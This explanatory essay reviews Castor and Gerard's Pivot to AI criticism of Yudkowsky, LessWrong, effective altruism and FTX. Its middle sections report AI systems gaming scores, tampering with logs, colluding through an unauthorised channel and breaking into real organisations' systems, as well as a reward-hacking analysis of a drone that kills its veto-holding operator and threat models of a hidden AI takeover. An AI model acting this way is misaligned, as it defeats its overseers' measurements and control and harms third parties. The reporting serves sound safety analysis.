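# Amy Castor, David Gerard and Pivot to AI on rationalists, effective altruism and AI doom

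## Who writes Pivot to AI, and whom it writes about

Pivot to AI is a website, podcast and video channel of hostile commentary on the artificial intelligence industry. Amy Castor and David Gerard, journalists who had written about cryptocurrency for years, started it in 2023 as an occasional series of essays on their personal blogs and moved it to its own site in June 2024. They have also attacked people who warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a view that critics call AI doom. Their charges, some made only by Gerard, are that the warnings come from an unqualified subculture, that this subculture captured the charitable movement called effective altruism, and that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies sell their products.

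### Two cryptocurrency journalists

Castor wrote for the cryptocurrency trade press. Her author page at Bitcoin Magazine holds 103 posts, and its biography describes her as a full-time freelancer who "enthusiastically follows Bitcoin and Ethereum". Her own blog is much less friendly to cryptocurrency. In *About Me*, Castor lists its posts by month. They include years of work on Tether, the company behind a digital coin with a promised value of one dollar, reports from successive hearings in the bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius, and the story of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange that collapsed. She also wrote for Foreign Policy, MIT Technology Review, Business Insider and Forbes.

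Gerard's career has been more varied. In *About the author*, Gerard (2017) describes himself as a retired Unix system administrator and music journalist. He has written two books, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), which shares its name with his news site, and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), on Facebook's attempt to launch a currency. He writes that his job as an administrator included keeping track of new technologies and advising against the bad ones, and he has done much the same since. In an older version of the page, he also called himself a volunteer spokesman for Wikipedia and for RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki. His quarrel with LessWrong, the web forum at the centre of the dispute over AI doom, began before Pivot to AI.

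Castor and Gerard were both covering cryptocurrency by February 2020, when, according to Gerard's blog, they travelled to Vancouver to give interviews for a CBC documentary on Quadriga. During the crash of 2022 and 2023 they published a series of bulletins titled "Crypto collapse", which ran through the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November 2022 and the bank failures of the following spring. They came to AI with practice in reading court filings and funding announcements, and a low opinion of the people who issue them. Neither biography mentions research in machine learning, so their reading of an investment deal probably deserves more trust than their verdicts on what a model can do.

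### "The same grift"

Gerard posted the first joint essay, "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI", on 3 June 2023. Castor and Gerard explained, half-jokingly, that crypto had gone quiet and half of its people were moving to AI, so they would too. They wrote that AI had turned out to be "the same grift", often with the same grifters behind it.

They begin by arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never stood for any particular technology since the term was coined in the 1950s. They list fifteen things that have gone under the label, from the 1966 chatbot ELIZA to Siri and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text), and conclude that these have nothing in common except a marketing banner. The label is loose, and people with something to sell do exploit that. But the list undercuts the conclusion, because several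 of the fifteen are neural networks. Perceptrons were an early kind, transformers are a later design, and most of today's large language models are transformers.

Castor and Gerard describe ChatGPT as a "stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". It produces text that follows statistically from the text before it and does not distinguish true from false. They say that exactly the same process produces its correct answers and the invented facts that users call hallucinations. They attribute the impression of a mind at work to the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to read understanding into even a crude program, which Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in the users of his program ELIZA. They give well-chosen examples, including two experienced lawyers who filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and a Texas A&M professor who gave his students zero after asking the chatbot whether it had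 written their essays.

Describing chatbots as autocomplete was useful in 2023 for explaining why they go wrong with such confidence, but it is a weaker account of what they can ever do. "Autocomplete" names the task on which a model trains, and predicting the next word of a text may require the model to learn a great deal about the subject. Training also involves more than prediction. In their second essay, Castor and Gerard themselves describe workers who write better responses for commercial models to learn from, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only continues whatever text it has seen.

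Castor and Gerard base the comparison with crypto mainly on investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which had published and later deleted a glowing profile of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had "gone full AI". Paradigm, founded to invest in crypto, had widened its focus to include AI. IBM was praising the convergence of AI and blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and Jeremy Allaire, head of the crypto company Circle, was saying that the two were made for each other. Castor and Gerard also cite the technology writer Anil Dash's observation that venture capitalists were repeating with AI what they had done with Uber, Airbnb and crypto, which was to break laws first and then get new laws written around the result.

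This is decent evidence that money and salesmanship moved from one boom to the next. It is weaker evidence about AI itself than Castor and Gerard want it to be. A crypto executive's announcement that blockchains need AI is evidence about the state of crypto, and venture capitalists chase whatever is rising, sound or not. A reader made a related objection in the comments under the essay, saying that AI was overhyped but worked. The reader used deep-learning computer vision on the job, but said that anything that used a blockchain ran better without one.

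Castor and Gerard partly concede the point. They write that the technology "is interesting and does things", and that code from GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, frequently works but comes with copyright trouble and security holes. Their word "grift" therefore applies less to the software than to how its backers want to use it, above all to cut labour costs. They cite the Hollywood writers then on strike, who expected studios to hand them chatbot drafts to repair at lower pay. They also cite the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline staff, four days after they unionised, with a chatbot that gave callers harmful advice.

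### From an essay to a weekday show

The second *Pivot to AI* essay, "Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain", appeared on Castor's blog in September 2023, and Gerard linked to it from his. It deals more with economics than the first. Castor and Gerard observe that the US Department of Defense paid for most earlier AI booms, and that when results disappointed, the funding stopped and an "AI winter" set in. This time the money was private. Venture capitalists put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2023, including $11 billion in May alone, while their total investment in startups fell by half from the year before. The Department requested $1.8 billion for AI for 2024.

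Many of the AI startups did little more than pass queries on to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Castor and Gerard could not see how the startups' backers would get their money out, short of finding "a greater fool". In crypto, investors could sell their coins to the public through an exchange.

Much of the rest concerns hidden labour. Data for machine learning needs tagging and filtering, and poorly paid workers, many of them in Africa, do it in small disconnected tasks. One Kenyan worker used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes and had it rate another chatbot's responses, so one AI was in effect training another. Facebook's assistant M had passed more than 70% of its queries to human staff. Kaedim, a startup that claimed to turn sketches into 3-D models by machine learning, was paying human modellers one to four dollars a job. The most concrete link to crypto in either essay is hardware.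 When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using miners in September 2022, they were left with a glut of video cards of the kind also used to train AI models. Hive Blockchain then moved into AI and dropped "Blockchain" from its name.

Castor and Gerard also judged in September 2023 that the technology was "running out of steam", and dismissed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as eight copies of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat. They were wrong about the technology, as later models went far beyond GPT-4. Funding did not run out when they expected either. In March 2026, Gerard used *Pivot to AI* to dispute the size of a single OpenAI funding round, which was announced at $110 billion. He put it at $25 billion "and some promises". Even $25 billion is more than half of what all AI startups had raised from venture capitalists in those six months of 2023.

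More instalments appeared under the same title in November 2023 and April 2024. On 24 June 2024 Gerard announced a separate site, with the pitch "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI". The pitch refers to the writer Molly White's running catalogue of crypto failures, and it fits reasonably well with the change from long, occasional essays to short, frequent items. That October the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian introduced Gerard as co-editor of the newsletter.

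Castor has since retired. Her blog lists nothing after August 2024, and she tells readers there that Gerard continues to run the site they launched together. He is now the sole named author of the podcast, which is described as "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday". Gerard's *Pivot to AI* feed had 333 episodes by about April 2026. Most run for six to nine minutes and have a matching blog post. Castor still shared a byline with Gerard on a piece of 28 May 2026 about the stock market flotation of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

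That piece returns to the question of how investors can exit. Its title likens the flotation to a crypto fraud, and Gerard, in *Pivot to AI*, sums it up as Musk "rugpulling" the listener's pension. In a rug pull, promoters sell out and leave buyers with worthless coins. The piece cites new rules at Nasdaq and FTSE Russell that bring large newcomers into share indexes faster. Funds that track an index have to buy what is in it, so on this view the greater fool of 2023 may be an ordinary saver.

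Gerard's 2026 interviews have the same emphasis. In February he and Stilgherrian discussed the economics of AI, chatbots left in charge of a business and Musk's plans for data centres in space, according to Stilgherrian's notes for *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*. In September he was a guest on *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, an episode of the New Zealand politics podcast 1/200. According to the host's summary, Gerard was "at pains to stress" that AI is a financial and economic story before it is a technical one. He said on the show that large language models are not a viable industry, that insiders are keeping the boom going until they can sell worthless equity, and that the crash will probably bring something worse than a recession. Mendelson, producer of the podcast *Stupid Sexy Privacy*, promoted another conversation with him in terms close to those of 2023, describing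 the AI bubble as a scam backed by venture capital, like crypto.

The show usually covers subjects other than extinction. Seven consecutive episodes from late February and early March 2026 were about layoffs at the payments company Block, water use at Google's data centres, copyright, OpenAI's funding, military chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and a troubled credit fund.

### The people on the other side

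Existential risk is the term the people they criticise would use themselves. It means a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. It covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known person who puts AI at the top of that list. The rationalist community grew up around his writing on reasoning and AI and around the website LessWrong. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

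Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or per hour. Many of its members give to global health charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets. Others are drawn to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermism leads easily to a concern with existential risk, because if nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can look like an enormous good.

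The groups share members, donors and a good deal of vocabulary. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most notorious donor, and EA money funded the organisers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction. But the groups are distinct. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities can call herself an effective altruist without ever reading LessWrong. A longtermist may worry more about pandemics than about AI, and a rationalist may have no interest in charity. A machine-learning researcher can fear extinction from AI without belonging to any of these circles, and an argument against Yudkowsky's credentials does not address that researcher's reasons.

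Castor and Gerard connect these groups much more closely. In the June 2023 essay they trace the warnings of doom to Yudkowsky, then have him say that the only hope is to give MIRI all your money, and add that this is "the most effective possible altruism". It is a good joke, but it does not accurately describe where effective altruists send their donations.

That essay, which both signed, contains nearly all of their joint case against these groups. The September essay has little on the subject beyond an opening quip about extinction talk as marketing. Gerard's writing on LessWrong and his earlier coverage of effective altruism are his own work, and Castor did not necessarily endorse all of it by signing the 2023 essays. The evidence for his views in 2026 is his episode titles and notes, and his interviewers' written accounts of their conversations with him.

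## The case against Yudkowsky and LessWrong

Castor and Gerard make their case against the people who warn of AI doom in about a page of the June 2023 essay. They argue that the warnings come from a man with no qualifications, that the scenarios come from science fiction, that the technology is nowhere near dangerous enough, and that the believers are themselves a danger. Only the claim about the technology bears directly on whether the warnings are true, and events since 2023 have tested it more than the others.

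### A man without qualifications

Castor and Gerard write that the warnings "originate with" Yudkowsky, and that his only achievements are fundraising and finishing a popular Harry Potter fan novel. He raised funds, they say, by persuading the investor Peter Thiel to pay for MIRI, "a research institute that does almost no research". Gerard was slightly more generous in the earlier *Ineffective altruism*, which he wrote alone. He describes MIRI there as a place where mathematicians do very little, but allows that it publishes an occasional paper. He adds that Thiel was a substantial funder until 2016 and that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has been the largest individual donor in recent years.

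Castor and Gerard are right about Yudkowsky's lack of formal credentials, since he is self-taught and has no degree. Their list of his achievements leaves out LessWrong, which he founded and where Gerard himself spent several years. It is fair to ask whether MIRI gave its donors good value, but the answer would not be evidence about how AI systems behave.

Castor and Gerard also get the history wrong. They credit the idea of runaway self-improving AI to Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines, and he added the condition that it be docile enough for people to control. Castor and Gerard also trace the doom scenarios to a 1920 play, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Yudkowsky started them.

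Credentials matter to a reader who cannot check an argument, but that reader should consider everyone who holds the view. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, both signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Castor and Gerard mention "various past AI luminaries" among the signatories. "Past" is an odd word for Bengio, who was then running one of the largest academic AI institutes in the world. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Leading scientists therefore disagree about the risk, and Yudkowsky's schooling does not help to settle the question.

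Castor and Gerard stress that Yudkowsky is "completely sincere" and suggest that this may be scarier than if he were lying. This concedes more than they seem to notice, because they later say that the people promoting AI doom are "running a grift". If Yudkowsky means every word, that charge must apply to other people, and they aim it mainly at company executives.

### Robots in revolt

Castor and Gerard write that all the doom scenarios come "straight out of science fiction", usually from allegories of slave revolts with robots in place of slaves. They trace the genre to Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots* and arguably to *Frankenstein* (1818).

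Fiction is a poor guide to whether something will happen, in either direction. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and they were later built. The AI in Yudkowsky's argument also differs from Čapek's robots, which rise up against the people who made them to work. It does not need a grievance, or any feeling about people at all. In the best-known illustration, to which Castor and Gerard allude, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything within reach, including us, because we are made of useful atoms. To answer the argument, a critic has to show either that engineers can choose goals well or that a machine with a badly chosen goal could do little harm.

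The point about fiction works better as an explanation of why people believe things too easily. A story everyone already knows from films needs less evidence to spread. Castor and Gerard had a very good example available.

### The drone that killed its operator

Two days before their essay appeared, news sites reported on a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone was sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had to approve each strike. He said the drone killed the operator because it earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission.

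The rogue drone simulation never happened. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the news site Vice, which had put the rogue drone in a headline, added three corrections. The Society explained that Hamilton had described a thought experiment as if his team had carried it out. Yudkowsky had already reacted online as though his warning had come true. Edouard Harris, who also works on AI safety and knew the team behind the scenario, told him that nobody had trained a model.

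Castor and Gerard are right about all of this, and Yudkowsky's haste deserves the mockery. But they also say the story "obviously doesn't make any sense" and ask why anyone would program an AI that way.

Nobody would need to program the drone to attack its operator. The story assumes reinforcement learning, a training method in which the makers write a rule for awarding points, the system tries things, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to more points. Suppose the makers want the drone to destroy only the sites its operator approves, but their rule gives it one point for each site it destroys and nothing for anything else. If it finds ten sites and the operator forbids three of the strikes, an obedient drone scores seven, while one that first puts the operator out of action scores ten. With *N* sites, of which the operator vetoes a share *v*, obedience scores (1 − *v*)*N*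 and removing the veto scores *N*. The gain from disobedience is *vN*, which is positive if the operator vetoes any site.

An obvious fix is to deduct points for killing the operator. If the deduction is larger than *vN*, the drone no longer gains points by killing the operator, but it still gains them by knocking down the radio mast that carries the veto. A better rule would give points only for approved strikes, and that might be enough for a drone with one narrow job. The problem grows with the number of things a system can do, because its makers cannot list all the bad ones in advance.

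This arithmetic describes what the rule rewards, which may differ from what a trained system does. The drone would have to stumble on the trick in simulation or work it out, and its makers would have to miss it. One reader objected in the comments under the essay that somebody would presumably notice during training and not deploy the drone. The same reader remembered a long list of real programs that had cheated on their goals, including one that learned to crash a computer game to avoid losing. Another reader had heard of a program that was supposed to debug a file and instead deleted it, which left no errors.

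Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also occurs in language models. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, found it in its own evaluations by monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. The models cheated even though they were aware that users did not want them to. This differs from older examples, in which the program could not tell what its makers had meant and a clearer instruction might have helped.

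### "Not within a million miles"

Castor and Gerard accept that an AI takeover is "not impossible". They object that the technology of 2023 was not "within a million miles" of it, and that pressing the autocomplete button would not destroy humanity. This was a fair description of ChatGPT in its first year. But Yudkowsky was warning about later systems, and Castor and Gerard did not estimate how quickly AI might become capable of a takeover.

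Three years on, companies were running models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their skill at hacking. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

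This resembled Hamilton's invented drone, with a scoring system in place of the operator. The agents' makers wanted an honest measurement of skill, but the agents targeted the measurement itself. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The inquiry was short. The three investigators spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to their opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI could redact their findings, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Some readers on LessWrong thought the terms were far too restrictive for an inquiry that OpenAI could present as independent.

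Anthropic similarly disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September it added a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others.

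The testers were partly at fault. Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers.

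After this, calling AI "autocomplete" is no longer very reassuring. Systems that grew out of the 2023 chatbots can work together for days, break into real companies and pursue a score in ways their makers did not intend. Castor and Gerard's claim about how far off the danger was depended on all of these abilities being remote, but they arrived in three years.

To cause human extinction, an AI would also have to keep a harmful goal for a long time, survive many people's attempts to switch it off, and have the physical means to overcome everyone. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test, and Anthropic had told Claude that its targets were imaginary. In both cases people found out what had happened and examined the records. The incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can pursue unintended goals and fairly strong evidence that they can get through computer security,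 but weak evidence about the further steps that extinction would require.

Yudkowsky would accept part of this. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that current AIs "are not deadly on that scale". His argument, which he and Nate Soares made at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about machines much smarter than people. The first step is that such machines may come soon, either from new research or from AI systems that improve the design of their successors. The second is that engineers build an AI by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the result behaves as they want, and nobody can tell from the numbers what else it will do. The third is that some methods of control that work on weaker systems will fail on far stronger ones. The last is that engineers usually discover such failures by trial and error,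 but a superhuman AI could hide the problem until it was ready to act, so the first serious error might leave nobody to correct it.

The second step looks sound, and the events of 2026 illustrate it well. The last two are more doubtful. If capability rises gradually, developers may see many smaller failures before a fatal one and learn from each. The Hugging Face affair is arguably one of these useful failures. But developers can only learn from failures they notice. The agents in that case tried to alter logs, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in by its own model. Even on the rationalists' forums, some complain that MIRI's theory makes many predictions about superintelligence and almost none about existing AI systems, which makes it hard to test before it is too late to matter.

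### Air strikes and a joke about bombs

In a March 2023 Time article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, limits on computing power and a record of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vice objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical AI more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. Castor and Gerard summarise the article as a call for air strikes on foreign data centres that run unregulated models, and add, "Not that he advocates violence, you understand."

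Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that people can foresee and avoid the force behind a law, but not violence by individuals. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he says, the great powers should first tell it to stop, and bomb the building with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He says opponents have invented quotations, including a proposal to nuke data centres. A reader then produced an older interview in which he had imagined the United States and China agreeing by treaty to use nuclear weapons, a remark he had since withdrawn and apologised for.

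Castor and Gerard's summary is loose, though not false, because it leaves out the international ban that the strikes were meant to protect. But "enforcing a treaty" is too mild, since the sentence in Time concerns a country that has not signed. One commenter on an effective altruism forum knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member unless that country has attacked first. Yudkowsky openly accepts some risk of war between nuclear powers. Whether his proposal is monstrous or prudent depends on how likely extinction is without it, which is a question about the technology.

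Castor and Gerard's other evidence is a remark from an "AI Safety" workshop, which they take from Twitter. A participant suggested building bombs in a Montana cabin and mailing them to OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a reference to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The remark ends in "lol", and one anonymous joke is very weak evidence of a threat.

The attack on Altman's house is a stronger point against Yudkowsky and LessWrong. According to the criminal complaint, the suspect had written that if he was going to advocate killing, he must lead by example. Two groups that campaign against AI had reportedly rejected him over his interest in violence. Yudkowsky's answer is largely practical. He argues that if one researcher or company disappears, others take over the work and buy the chips, so an attack would change nothing except the movement's reputation. Some LessWrong readers found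 this unsatisfying because it appears to leave open what he would say if violence did work. He has answered that elsewhere by pointing to his older essay on why humans should not let ends justify means.

None of this bears on whether the belief is true. In 1945 it was reasonable to fear that nuclear weapons would spread and that countries would use them, and an attack on a uranium mine would not have made that fear less reasonable. Castor and Gerard have a stronger point if they mean only that people who expect the end of the world need watching.

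### Gerard's own history with LessWrong

Gerard knows this community from his own time on LessWrong, where he posted more than 3,000 comments, most of them civil, between October 2010 and 2014. His early RationalWiki article about the site praised much of the writing but complained of a personality cult around Yudkowsky. By early 2014 he was calling much of LessWrong repellent.

Gerard returned most often to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. It imagines a benevolent future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Since many of them would be dead, it would torture simulations of them. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made it famous. In *Ineffective altruism*, Gerard says that he wrote most of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, and that it lists everything a person must believe for the idea to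 make any sense. Those beliefs have to include that you should fear for a copy of yourself as you would for yourself, and that a machine could gain something by punishing people for decisions they had already made. The case for extinction risk from AI doesn't depend on either belief, so although the basilisk shows how strange LessWrong could get, it is a poor guide to why anyone there worries about AI.

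Gerard has also been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. Writers sympathetic to the rationalists have examined his edits in detail and say he dominated the article on LessWrong for years, gave the basilisk undue space and tied the site to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of the online far right. One source he cited for that link was an essay about *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer that he had helped research and edit. He had earlier added a survey in which fewer than 2% of the site's members called themselves neoreactionaries, but he later removed it.

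The complaint with the most serious outcome concerned Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the most widely read rationalist blogger. Gerard gave the New York Times a great deal of material for a critical article about Alexander, published in February 2021, while he was the most active editor of Alexander's Wikipedia page. He called the accusation of a conflict of interest bizarre and asked for evidence from Wikipedia itself. Other editors voted to ban him from the topic.

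When a critic asked him for comment in 2024, Gerard replied that he could not see it as a productive use of his time. His critics are partisan too, and several LessWrong readers who accepted the record of his edits objected to the amateur psychology that came with it. Gerard is a well-informed but hostile witness, and press accounts of LessWrong that may originate with him warrant caution. Neither his dislike of LessWrong nor Yudkowsky's lack of a degree has any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

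## The case against effective altruism after FTX

Gerard posted *Ineffective altruism* on 6 February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed and four months before the first joint essay. Most of its criticisms concern money and judgement rather than AI.

### A movement "in a trenchcoat"

Gerard begins with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that we should help people far away just as we help those nearby. Gerard thinks this "isn't a bad idea" and tells his readers that they are probably richer than they realise and should do more. By his account, several groups inspired by Singer began in the early 2000s to measure what charities achieve, and came together in the early 2010s as effective altruism, which he calls "multiple disparate movements in a trenchcoat".

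The rationalists then "more or less" took over effective altruism, Gerard writes. He says the other groups wanted ordinary charity to do more per dollar and found the AI faction embarrassing, but nobody could dismiss its ideas because it kept doing "the organisational heavy lifting". A minority could plausibly gain influence this way without a plot. Gerard also says that Yudkowsky came up with the name "effective altruism". Even if he did, naming a movement does not give someone control of it, and by Gerard's own dates, people had already been evaluating charities for years.

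Gerard concedes that many people in the movement are "sincerely working their backsides off" to improve the world, and that keeping track of results is reasonable. He directs his anger at the leaders and at what he sees as a worship of wealth, and he cites press reports of the abuse of women in the movement.

### Affinity fraud

FTX was an exchange where customers left money and coins for safekeeping. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which Caroline Ellison ran. Both were effective altruists. Alameda gambled with FTX customers' deposits and lost. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

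Gerard reads the relationship as affinity fraud, in which a swindler exploits the trust of a group he belongs to. He writes that the pair worked hard to promote crypto, and FTX in particular, to effective altruists. To show how far the movement came to depend on them, he quotes a member who said in 2021 that its "portfolio" was "highly tilted towards Facebook and FTX". He concludes that Bankman-Fried cheated the movement's hard-working members as badly as he cheated any FTX creditor.

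The comparison to affinity fraud goes too far. In an ordinary affinity fraud, the group hands over its own savings. At FTX, the savings mostly belonged to the exchange's customers, while effective altruist organisations received grants. Some people had left jobs to work on projects that FTX then could not pay for. That was a real loss, but depositors lost money they already had. Gerard's label fits better if we count reputation, because effective altruists gave Bankman-Fried a good name, which is useful to someone who wants strangers to deposit money with him.

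The essay also gives a second explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Gerard warns that "doing bad to do good" can become an excuse for doing the bad thing for money. On this view, effective altruist reasoning helped cause the fraud, and effective altruists were more than Bankman-Fried's dupes. His career gives this some support. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and became a fierce critic of it, recounts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Bankman-Fried went to work at the trading firm Jane Street after talking to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. He planned to earn a lot and give it away, so he belonged to the movement well before he had an exchange to promote.

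Effective altruists themselves argued after the collapse over whether their views justified fraud. One wrote on their forum that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare, cares about the far future and expects dangerous AI soon must "unavoidably" endorse fraud to pay for AI safety. Another replied that higher stakes also increase the harm from losing people's trust, so fraud still does more harm than good. In this case it did, since the fraud wiped out the funding it might have protected. But the reply relies on the would-be fraudster weighing the harm honestly. A third member recognised this problem, noting that the people who make the largest fortunes tend to be the least afraid of risk and are also the most likely to ignore a warning about it. The same member added that Bankman-Fried may simply have dreaded the embarrassment of his losses, like many traders who had never heard of utilitarianism.

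### What effective altruists could have known

Gerard's most damaging charge is that the trustees of the UK Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed allegations of unethical business practices by Bankman-Fried as far back as 2018, when he had only Alameda, and took no action. He cites the news site Semafor.

The usual defence is that almost nobody saw the fraud coming. In early 2022 about 40 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1%. Professional investors, who had more to lose and better access to the books, also missed the fraud. This defence is reasonable for an ordinary member who took a grant, but weaker for the trustees, who had heard complaints that most forecasters had not. Some members also thought 1% was far too low for a crypto exchange, and one guessed that the rate of fraud alone might be 5%.

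Even if 1% was the right estimate, it might have justified more caution, because so much of the movement's money came from one man. One forum member listed what people could have known at the time: about half of Alameda's staff had left at once, and FTX's chief compliance officer had reportedly featured in a leaked recording about covering up a cheating scandal at an online poker company. Others objected that this was hindsight, since a movement would have to investigate dozens of such risks without knowing which would come true. One commenter made the more searching point that members' main mistake was never thinking to ask about fraud, rather than misjudging its probability.

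One effective altruist, writing anonymously, admitted to still having a sticker by the bed that read "What Would SBF Do?", which another attendee had made for a 2022 conference. Several members thought the movement could have taken the money without making its donor a hero. The team that ran FTX's grants for long-term causes resigned together. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, writes that members of the movement universally condemned the fraud and that every large enough movement contains people who do evil. Brennan's point is fair but incomplete, because few movements feature such a person in their publicity.

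Gerard's complaints about spending vary more in strength. He writes that leaders spent the FTX money on "a castle or two" and illustrates the essay with Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. He does not trace a payment from FTX to the Abbey, and FTX was not the movement's only large donor. The purchase is still easy to criticize because the buyers judge other charities by what each dollar achieves. He is more specific about Protect Our Future, the main public channel for Bankman-Fried's political donations. It claimed to focus on preventing pandemics, but according to Gerard it spent its money getting pro-crypto candidates into safe Democratic seats. He credits effective altruists' own forum with looking into this.

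He also noted that the UK Charity Commission had an open inquiry into the Effective Ventures Foundation, which FTX had substantially funded, though an open inquiry is not a finding against anyone. He correctly predicted that FTX's bankruptcy managers would try to recover charitable donations. They later sought about $5 million that they said had gone to a non-profit to help it buy a historic hotel, a venue for rationalist and effective altruist events.

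### Did the AI wing take over?

Gerard's takeover claim looks stronger now than it did in 2023, and some of the best evidence for it comes from effective altruists. 80,000 Hours began by helping people compare causes and choose careers, but has since made AI its strategic focus. On university campuses, AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups. One unhappy member wrote that, to some degree, organisers had always measured their programmes' success mainly by how many people moved into AI careers. If so, the organisers already favoured AI while students thought they were weighing it against malaria with an open mind.

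The same writer describes, with some details fictionalised, a retreat of about 25 people held by a former effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, while the writer would once have expected around 70%. A talk about earning money to donate it drew polite nods and a few offended looks.

But many of these people were leaving effective altruism, not running it for the benefit of AI. They had begun to call themselves people who work on AI safety, and some disparaged the movement that had introduced them to the subject. Gerard describes the AI faction as an embarrassment to the charity workers, but by 2025 effective altruism had become an embarrassment to the AI faction, partly because of FTX. Some safety groups had also played down extinction to attract talented recruits. The summary reading for one introductory course covered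 discrimination, copyright and worker exploitation first, and a few people who had finished the course seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction.

One of the movement's founders responded in 2025 with a plan to revive it. He wanted effective altruists to keep working on global health, animals and pandemics, and also to help society through the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. His new causes included the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the use of AI to seize power, so the plan largely meant more work on AI for a movement that AI safety had already taken over.

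Effective altruists mostly attribute the shift to the speed of AI progress, and a movement that promises to follow the evidence ought to be able to change its priorities. It is hard to settle whether this was a capture or a change of mind, because the people who judged the evidence had often come through programmes that favoured AI. "More or less taken over" is a fair description of where the movement's ambitious young members went, but a poor one of its donations, which shifted less completely. Brennan points out that large funders such as Open Philanthropy took a portfolio approach, making some grants for people alive now and others for the long-term future.

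### The 10^54 people

Gerard mocks longtermists for giving more weight to 10^54 "hypothetical emulated humans" than to people suffering now. An emulated human would be a computer simulation of a brain, detailed enough to have a mind of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom got numbers of this size by estimating how many such minds our descendants could run if they spread through space. His figure of 10^54 was for years of simulated life, or 10^52 lives of a century each, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

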